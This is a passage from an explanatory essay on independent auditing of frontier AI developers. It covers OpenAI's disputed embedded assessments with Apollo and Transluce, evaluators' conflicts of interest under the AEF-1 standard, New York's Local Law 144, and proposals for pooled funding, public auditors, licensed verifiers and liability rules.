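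OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors had deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary decision to admit them. He accepted that the programme might satisfy OpenAI's commitments under an accord with the White House, but concluded that it fell short of what Altman had promised.

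The programme had already lost some of its supporters inside the company. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, who had been its technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The reasons are disputed. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to work as they used to, including with outside safety organisations. If they are right, an assessor with generous terms on paper could still learn little, because employees would be afraid to help. After the November announcement, Korbak called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back.

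By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about what they had agreed. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access the company intended to give. Chen also said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks were continuing. Nightingale argued in a memo that the access on offer was too limited to test the claims Apollo was supposed to assess.

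The talks continue, and Apollo may yet get more access. But on both accounts, OpenAI decides how much access to give after it has announced the assessment and received credit for it. Before it had an agreement, Apollo warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings carried little weight in decisions. Apollo also showed some independence by openly criticising OpenAI while its access was still under negotiation, when an evaluator has most reason to keep quiet.

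Other assessors face the same temptation. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore be writing a report on OpenAI while it wants OpenAI to agree to a larger project.

### Shared funders and former colleagues

Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher and blogger, thinks the problem goes beyond the terms of any one agreement. His *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) criticises the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations, including METR and Transluce, that had called in an open letter for frontier companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman argues that many of the members are not independent themselves, because billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that support the evaluators, and staff move freely among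 the companies, charities and evaluators.

One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs a member organisation called Guidelight. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, directed an AI programme at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, and co-founded a research institute funded by effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it will do the most good. The three researchers OpenAI fired had similar careers. One helped found Apollo, and another led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI.

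Under METR's conflict-of-interest policy, staff should ask whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman applies this test to the whole field and thinks many people would trust its assessments less. He asks readers to imagine the same arrangement with BP and Shell as the companies and an oil-funded charity paying for the evaluators.

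The comparison is a fair challenge to the evaluators' legitimacy, but it is weak evidence of which way their reports lean. An oil investor who funds research on pollution probably hopes for reassuring results. Many donors to AI evaluation give because they fear that AI will cause a catastrophe, so their influence might make evaluators more alarmed, even if some donors also hold shares in AI companies. The influence is more likely to affect which questions evaluators choose. OpenAI's first embedded assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, where people in this circle tend to see the greatest danger. An evaluator with a different background might have begun with harm to users or workers. This would be capture through a shared outlook, which can happen without anyone slanting a finding.

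### Gaps in the evaluators' own standard

After that post, people involved in the Forum pointed Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, its standard for the minimum conditions of an independent evaluation. Transluce will use the standard to document the terms of its work at OpenAI. Bak-Coleman replied in December. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) describes several conflicts of interest that an evaluator could have and still pass the AEF-1 checklist.

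Under section 2.4, evaluators must state whether any of their staff "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor. They can truthfully answer no about someone who left the developer last month, has just finished consulting for it, or has a job offer from it. Scientific journals usually cover past ties as well. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, for example, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

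Bak-Coleman found a case of each kind. An evaluator involved in METR's assessment of Anthropic, which METR published in November 2026 before the company's stock market flotation, was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks but still answered "no" on simultaneous employment. A researcher who had recently left OpenAI for METR worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the move. A third person consulted for OpenAI and contributed to the documentation of its model GPT-4o, then co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating that model.

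The standard also only partly covers an evaluator's ties to the developer's competitors. Section 2.2 bars the developer under evaluation from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator, but does not rule out control by a competitor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it to meet the standard, but could continue the assessment. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. He contrasts AEF-1 with the rules of two American heart associations, which let experts with ties to a competing product discuss a recommendation but not vote on it.

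He also argues that the checklist would miss shares held by an evaluator's sibling and stakes held by its donors, and that AEF-1 cannot stop the prospect of future access from influencing an evaluation. That last problem would be hard to fix with any disclosure form. An evaluator can declare a past job, but nearly every evaluator hopes to be useful enough to be invited back, so declaring that hope would tell readers nothing new.

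### How good are the replies?

Disclosure does not remove a conflict of interest, though evaluators can answer that it lets readers judge their ties for themselves. AEF-1 contains a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts as well as the specific questions, and the public knows about the job talks at METR because METR reported them. But a reader who learns that an evaluator was negotiating for a job cannot tell how much to discount the evaluator's conclusions, if at all. Removing that person from the assessment would have avoided this problem.

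Excluding everyone with past ties to developers would be harder, because much of the knowledge needed to examine a frontier training run exists only in a handful of companies, and people who have it have often worked for or alongside one of them. Excluding them all would make evaluators more independent but might leave them less able to find problems. This justifies hiring former employees after a reasonable interval, but not letting someone assess a company while seeking a job there, since a colleague could usually take over. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, the latter a common way to slow moves between inspectors and the companies they inspect. How much the cooling-off periods help will depend on their length and on whether they cover people leaving the assessors as well as people leaving OpenAI.

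The evaluators' best defence is their record of publishing unwelcome results. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents, and OpenAI then extended that monitoring. The METR assessment that involved the job talks examined Anthropic's use of AI to speed up the development of its own models. According to NPR, it alarmed people in the field and prompted calls for new regulation. Even if the job talks softened the assessment, it was still uncomfortable reading for Anthropic.

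These reports show that evaluators who depend on access can still embarrass the companies that grant it. The reports cannot show how often evaluators missed a problem or toned down a finding, because those cases go unpublished. No one can recheck an assessment at OpenAI the way the engineers rechecked readings in Gujarat unless OpenAI permits it.

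## Would mandatory or publicly funded audits solve the problem?

Making audits compulsory would not be enough, because a developer can still shape a compulsory audit. At present, a frontier developer usually decides whether to have an audit, who carries it out, who pays, which standard applies, what the auditor sees and what happens to the findings. Most reformers would remove only some of these six powers, and the developer can often use the rest to regain the influence it lost.

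### What happened when New York City required audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and began enforcing in July 2023, covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. An employer that uses one must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. Farley and Lansang (2025) point out in *AI Auditing* that the city also gave auditors exact formulas. The auditor divides the share of each group that the tool selects by the share for the most-selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75.

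The law therefore no longer lets employers decide whether to have an audit, and it gives them less control over the standard. But employers, or the vendors of the tools, still hire and pay the auditors, and Farley and Lansang note that the city does little to oversee those auditors. The law also sets no failing score. An employer whose tool does badly can publish the result and keep using the tool, unless someone brings a case under ordinary discrimination law.

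For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which applies only to tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool does so, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

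In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department responsible for enforcement relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Relying on complaints works poorly here because rejected candidates may never learn that a tool was involved, especially if the employer posted no notice.

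The Center for Democracy and Technology thinks the law was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Some of the law's failings are specific to New York, and a broader law with an active enforcer would surely produce more audits. Nearly every US public company has its accounts audited, because it cannot sell shares to the public otherwise. But those companies still choose and pay their auditors, so even a well-enforced mandate leaves auditors with an incentive to be lenient.

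### Choosing and paying the auditor

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared audit systems in fields including finance, health, transport and environmental protection. It concluded that a third-party audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from an internal one if the company picks and pays the auditor, controls the scope and access, and faces few consequences afterwards. The paper favours having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund. An oversight board would set rules on independence and discipline auditors who broke them.

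Their evidence includes the Gujarat experiment and research on vehicle testing in the United States. Car owners tend to stop using emissions-testing stations that fail their cars, and stations with more opportunities to sell other services pass more cars that should fail. The sums at stake are tiny compared with those in an AI company's audit, so these studies suggest that even customers who aren't rich or powerful can get a lenient inspection as long as they can go elsewhere.

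Familiarity can have a similar effect. A study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient at sites they had visited before. This supports changing auditors regularly, but studies of rotation in financial auditing have had mixed results. A new auditor also has to learn how the company works, and in frontier AI it may take months to understand a developer's training and monitoring systems.

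*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, July 2025) proposes separating developers from their auditors through an AI Assessment Fund. Leading developers would pay into the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company spending $19 billion would pay about $10 million, and one spending $100 billion would pay $50 million, roughly what large US companies pay for financial audits. An independent non-profit would run the fund, set the eligibility rules and rotate the assessors.

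Under the fund, developers would no longer choose their auditor or pay it directly, but they would still decide whether to join. Koivula and Tlaie say assessors need sufficient access and a protected channel for reporting interference, but a fund has no legal power to guarantee either.

The other institution is a federal clearinghouse, which the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes. It would accredit auditors and assign them to audits, so a public body would choose the auditor. Fees from developers that opt in would fund it. The weakness is that participation is voluntary, and the companies with the most to fear from a strict auditor have the most reason to stay out.

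*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and co-authors, proposes more modest safeguards, including fees that do not depend on the result, limits on how much an auditor may depend financially on one client, and cooling-off periods. These rules restrict the client-pays model but do not replace it. For example, fixed fees prevent a developer from paying extra for a good report, but not from hiring a different auditor the next year.

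Limits on financial dependence are also hard to apply in such a small market. If a specialist firm audited all six companies that have signed the White House accord, and each paid the same, the firm would get about 17% of its income from each. With two clients, it would get 50% from each. A large accounting firm could easily stay within the limit, but it might know less about AI and want to sell the developer other services.

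### Setting the standard

An auditor whom the developer neither chose nor paid could still produce an uninformative report by applying a weak standard. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, therefore call for a permanent body to write and revise the rules for AI audits. They think fixed standards can do harm because such standards quickly go out of date. In early 2023, for example, the program AutoGPT linked several instances of a language model to pursue multi-step plans. Developers' internal audits had not tested for this because people had assumed that models that only produced text could not do it.

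The board would also have auditors examine how a developer builds its models and whether its staff take safety seriously, as inspectors do in aviation and nuclear power. Developers, auditors, governments and the public would all have a continuing say. But the proposal transfers only the power to set the standard to the board, so a developer could still shop around for the auditor who interpreted its rules most leniently.

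*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed creating their own standards body to test advanced models before release. The talks followed a July essay in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates US brokers. Manheim and colleagues argue that industry-led standards lack credibility. The SEC supervises the brokers' regulator, and without a comparable supervisor, an AI version would only move power over testing from each developer to all of them together.

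Farley and Lansang propose more than a standards board. They want the government to require audits of at least some AI systems. They also want an oversight agency, modeled on the PCAOB, to certify the auditors, review their work and publish the results. They expect this supervision to stop clients from swaying auditors with the prospect of future business. The PCAOB's inspection results are weak evidence for this, and developers would still choose and pay their auditors under their proposal.

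### Guaranteeing access

Raji and colleagues consider lack of access the most serious weakness in AI auditing. Every established audit system they surveyed gives auditors some confidential information, but people who study AI systems from outside have faced legal threats. Facebook, for instance, sent a cease-and-desist demand to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising. Raji and colleagues propose that vetted auditors test a protected system without taking a copy. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) already tests facial recognition this way, with companies letting it query their software through an interface.

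Developers may object that audits would expose trade secrets. Farley and Lansang reply that legislatures can limit trade-secret protection, and cite a 1937 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a law making fertiliser producers print a chemical analysis on their packages. The comparison is limited because competitors could learn far more from a frontier model's code than from a fertiliser's chemical analysis. But auditors need only see the material, not publish it, so the objection is stronger against public disclosure than against auditor access.

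One way to guarantee access is for public bodies to do the audits. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), studied nine audit systems, including those for nuclear cybersecurity and aircraft safety. Government tended to be more involved where risks were severe and uncertain, claims were costly to check and auditors needed sensitive information. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public oversight could handle tests that don't require this access, along with reviews of governance and security.

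For the most sensitive tests, this would simultaneously change who chooses the evaluator, who pays, who sets the standard and who controls access. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they studied how responsibilities are divided, not which division works best. So the fact that governments inspect nuclear plants doesn't prove that they would inspect AI models well.

### Acting on the findings

Most of the proposals cover this power in the least detail. Raji and colleagues would put audit reports in a registry, with summaries open to the public or to vetted readers. Publication would make it harder for a company to hide a bad result, but the Belfer Center study found few documented responses even to findings that were already public. A registry seems unlikely to bring many more responses unless a regulator can demand them.

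Farley and Lansang come closer to requiring action. They propose giving a developer that fails an audit a fixed period to fix its system, during which it could not be held liable for harm the system caused. They hope this would encourage developers to tell auditors everything. But people injured by the system would have no claim during that period, when the danger is best documented. A narrower version might delay regulators' penalties but let victims sue.

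### Where US policy stands

The main proposal in Congress relies on independent verification organizations, private bodies that the government licenses to check AI developers. In the usual version, the government sets safety outcomes, and the verifiers compete to certify that developers meet them. The idea appeared in the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of June 2026. According to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July, has succeeded that draft. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would audit how the developers manage risk and report to federal overseers. OpenAI supports the bill, but Congress has not enacted it.

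The bill would stop developers from going without an audit and make it harder for them to keep findings from the government. Developers would still typically choose and pay their verifier. This matters more than in financial auditing because the verifiers would also develop technical standards. A developer choosing a verifier would also be choosing a standard, and a verifier that wants customers has a reason to offer an easy one. The licensing body could prevent this by setting a strict minimum and withdrawing licences, but it would need to understand the subject well enough to recognise a weak standard.

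Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 that creates a pilot with up to five verifiers. California's SB 813, which would have protected certified developers from lawsuits, failed. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the approach.

The White House has preferred voluntary commitments. Under an executive order of 2 June, the government may examine the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if developers agree (Newsday, 2026). In September, a group of advocates objected that the framework for these reviews was confidential (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The reviews are a form of public evaluation, but outsiders cannot judge how demanding they are.

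The White House accord followed on 29 September. In it, six companies agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls, bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The same six later promised to hire auditors by the end of the year. Basu (2026) summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

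The accord does not say who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) correctly points out in *Schellman CEO*. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules on who may provide it.

Under the deadlines they accepted in early December, according to Stan, the companies have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for their safety controls, a month after the deadline for hiring an auditor. Some auditors may therefore start work before they have standards to audit against, and those standards will be the company's own. In Goodman and Tréhu's terms, this is an assessment, not an audit. The companies also "aim" to hold a first board committee meeting by the end of January.

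The table compares the main proposals and policies.

| Proposal or policy | What it takes from the developer | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 (employers) | Deciding whether to have an audit, part of the standard | Choosing and paying the auditor, acting on findings |
| Raji and colleagues | Choosing and paying the auditor, the standard, access, control over publication | Acting on findings; whether audits should be compulsory is left open |
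| Manheim and colleagues | The standard | Choosing and paying the auditor |
| Farley and Lansang | Deciding whether to have an audit, the standard, access, some control over repairs | Choosing and paying the auditor |
| AI Assessment Fund | Choosing the auditor and paying it directly | Deciding whether to join, access, acting on findings |
| Stein and colleagues | For the most sensitive tests, choosing and paying the evaluator, the standard and access | Acting on findings, which the study does not cover |
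| *Frontier AI Auditing* safeguards | Some uses of fees and job offers to influence auditors | Choosing and paying the auditor |
| FRONTIER Act | Deciding whether to have an audit, keeping findings from the government | Choosing among licensed verifiers, paying them |
| White House accord | Nothing that anyone can enforce | All six powers |

### Could public bodies do the job?

Supporters of private verifiers argue that legislators and agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies that build it, and that fixed rules cannot keep up. Public bodies have missed important problems. NIST tested facial recognition for years without measuring differences between demographic groups, until outside researchers exposed them in commercial products in 2018. When NIST did measure them, it found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people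 than white men. The agency had the skill to measure the problem earlier but had not thought to do so, which suggests that public evaluators need outside critics as well as experts.

Staffing is a bigger obstacle. Stein and colleagues estimate that public auditing of advanced AI could need hundreds of employees in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union. Governments would have to compete for them with some of the best-paying companies in the world. Private evaluators face the same competition, though, and neither they nor governments have worked out how to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls this notoriously difficult. A government can also appoint private specialists, who would then want to please the government rather than the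 developer to get their next contract.

Regulators can sometimes act quickly. In 2005, the US communications regulator gave internet telephone companies 120 days to connect their customers to emergency services, and a federal court upheld the order. But the regulator knew exactly what it wanted in that case, and acting quickly is harder when an agency first has to work out what a safe model looks like.

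Political capture may be the more serious danger. The Federation of American Scientists warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. One of them, *Slaughter*, concerned the President's power to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission. Farley and Lansang suggested attaching their oversight agency to that commission to preserve the agency's independence, but that independence now looks much less secure. The SEC's recent shake-up of the PCAOB shows how quickly an overseer's position can change.

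If a clearinghouse assigned qualified auditors at random, as the economists did in Gujarat, officials would have fewer chances to steer a friendly auditor towards a favoured company. Publishing the standards and results would also help outsiders notice interference. Neither measure would stop a government from openly weakening the standards or declining to act on what auditors found.

### Is pooled industry money still industry money?

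Pooled funding still comes from the companies being audited, but if a common fund assigns the auditors, no single company can reward leniency or punish candour. The companies still share an interest in mild assessments, however, and if contributions are voluntary, they could all threaten to reduce them. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to bring together the founding members and provide the initial funding, which would give the industry influence when the rules are being written.

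A compulsory levy would largely remove that threat. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, public companies must pay fees that fund the PCAOB. Governments could also pay directly. In its *Position Statement*, the think-tank interface calls for the EU and its member states to use grants and competitions to support a market for outside assessors, and for the EU's AI Office to accredit them. Public funding avoids dependence on developers, but legislators can cut it. A levy set by law for several years at a time would be harder for the industry or a hostile government to withdraw.

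### Could certification protect companies from lawsuits?

Connecticut's pilot will let certification help a company in court without protecting it completely, while California's failed bill would have offered a shield against claims for harm. Supporters can argue that a voluntary scheme needs a reward like this because developers would otherwise have little reason to submit to it. But the reward also makes a lenient certificate more valuable. Under a full shield, a poor audit would mislead the public and could also prevent people harmed by the system from recovering their losses. Connecticut's approach is safer because a court can still hear evidence that the certificate was worthless.

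AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that misjudged a developer's risk would have to pay for the mistake, so it would have a stronger reason to investigate carefully than an auditor who loses only some reputation, even though the developer was its customer. Insurance works best for ordinary harms, where losses are frequent enough to price. An insurer whose policy pays out at most $1 billion will lose the same amount whether an accident causes $1 billion of damage or $100 billion, so it has no extra reason to guard against the larger disaster. Koivula and Tlaie also doubt that insurers can easily handle risks that could affect the whole world at once, which are the risks that worry many supporters of frontier AI audits most.
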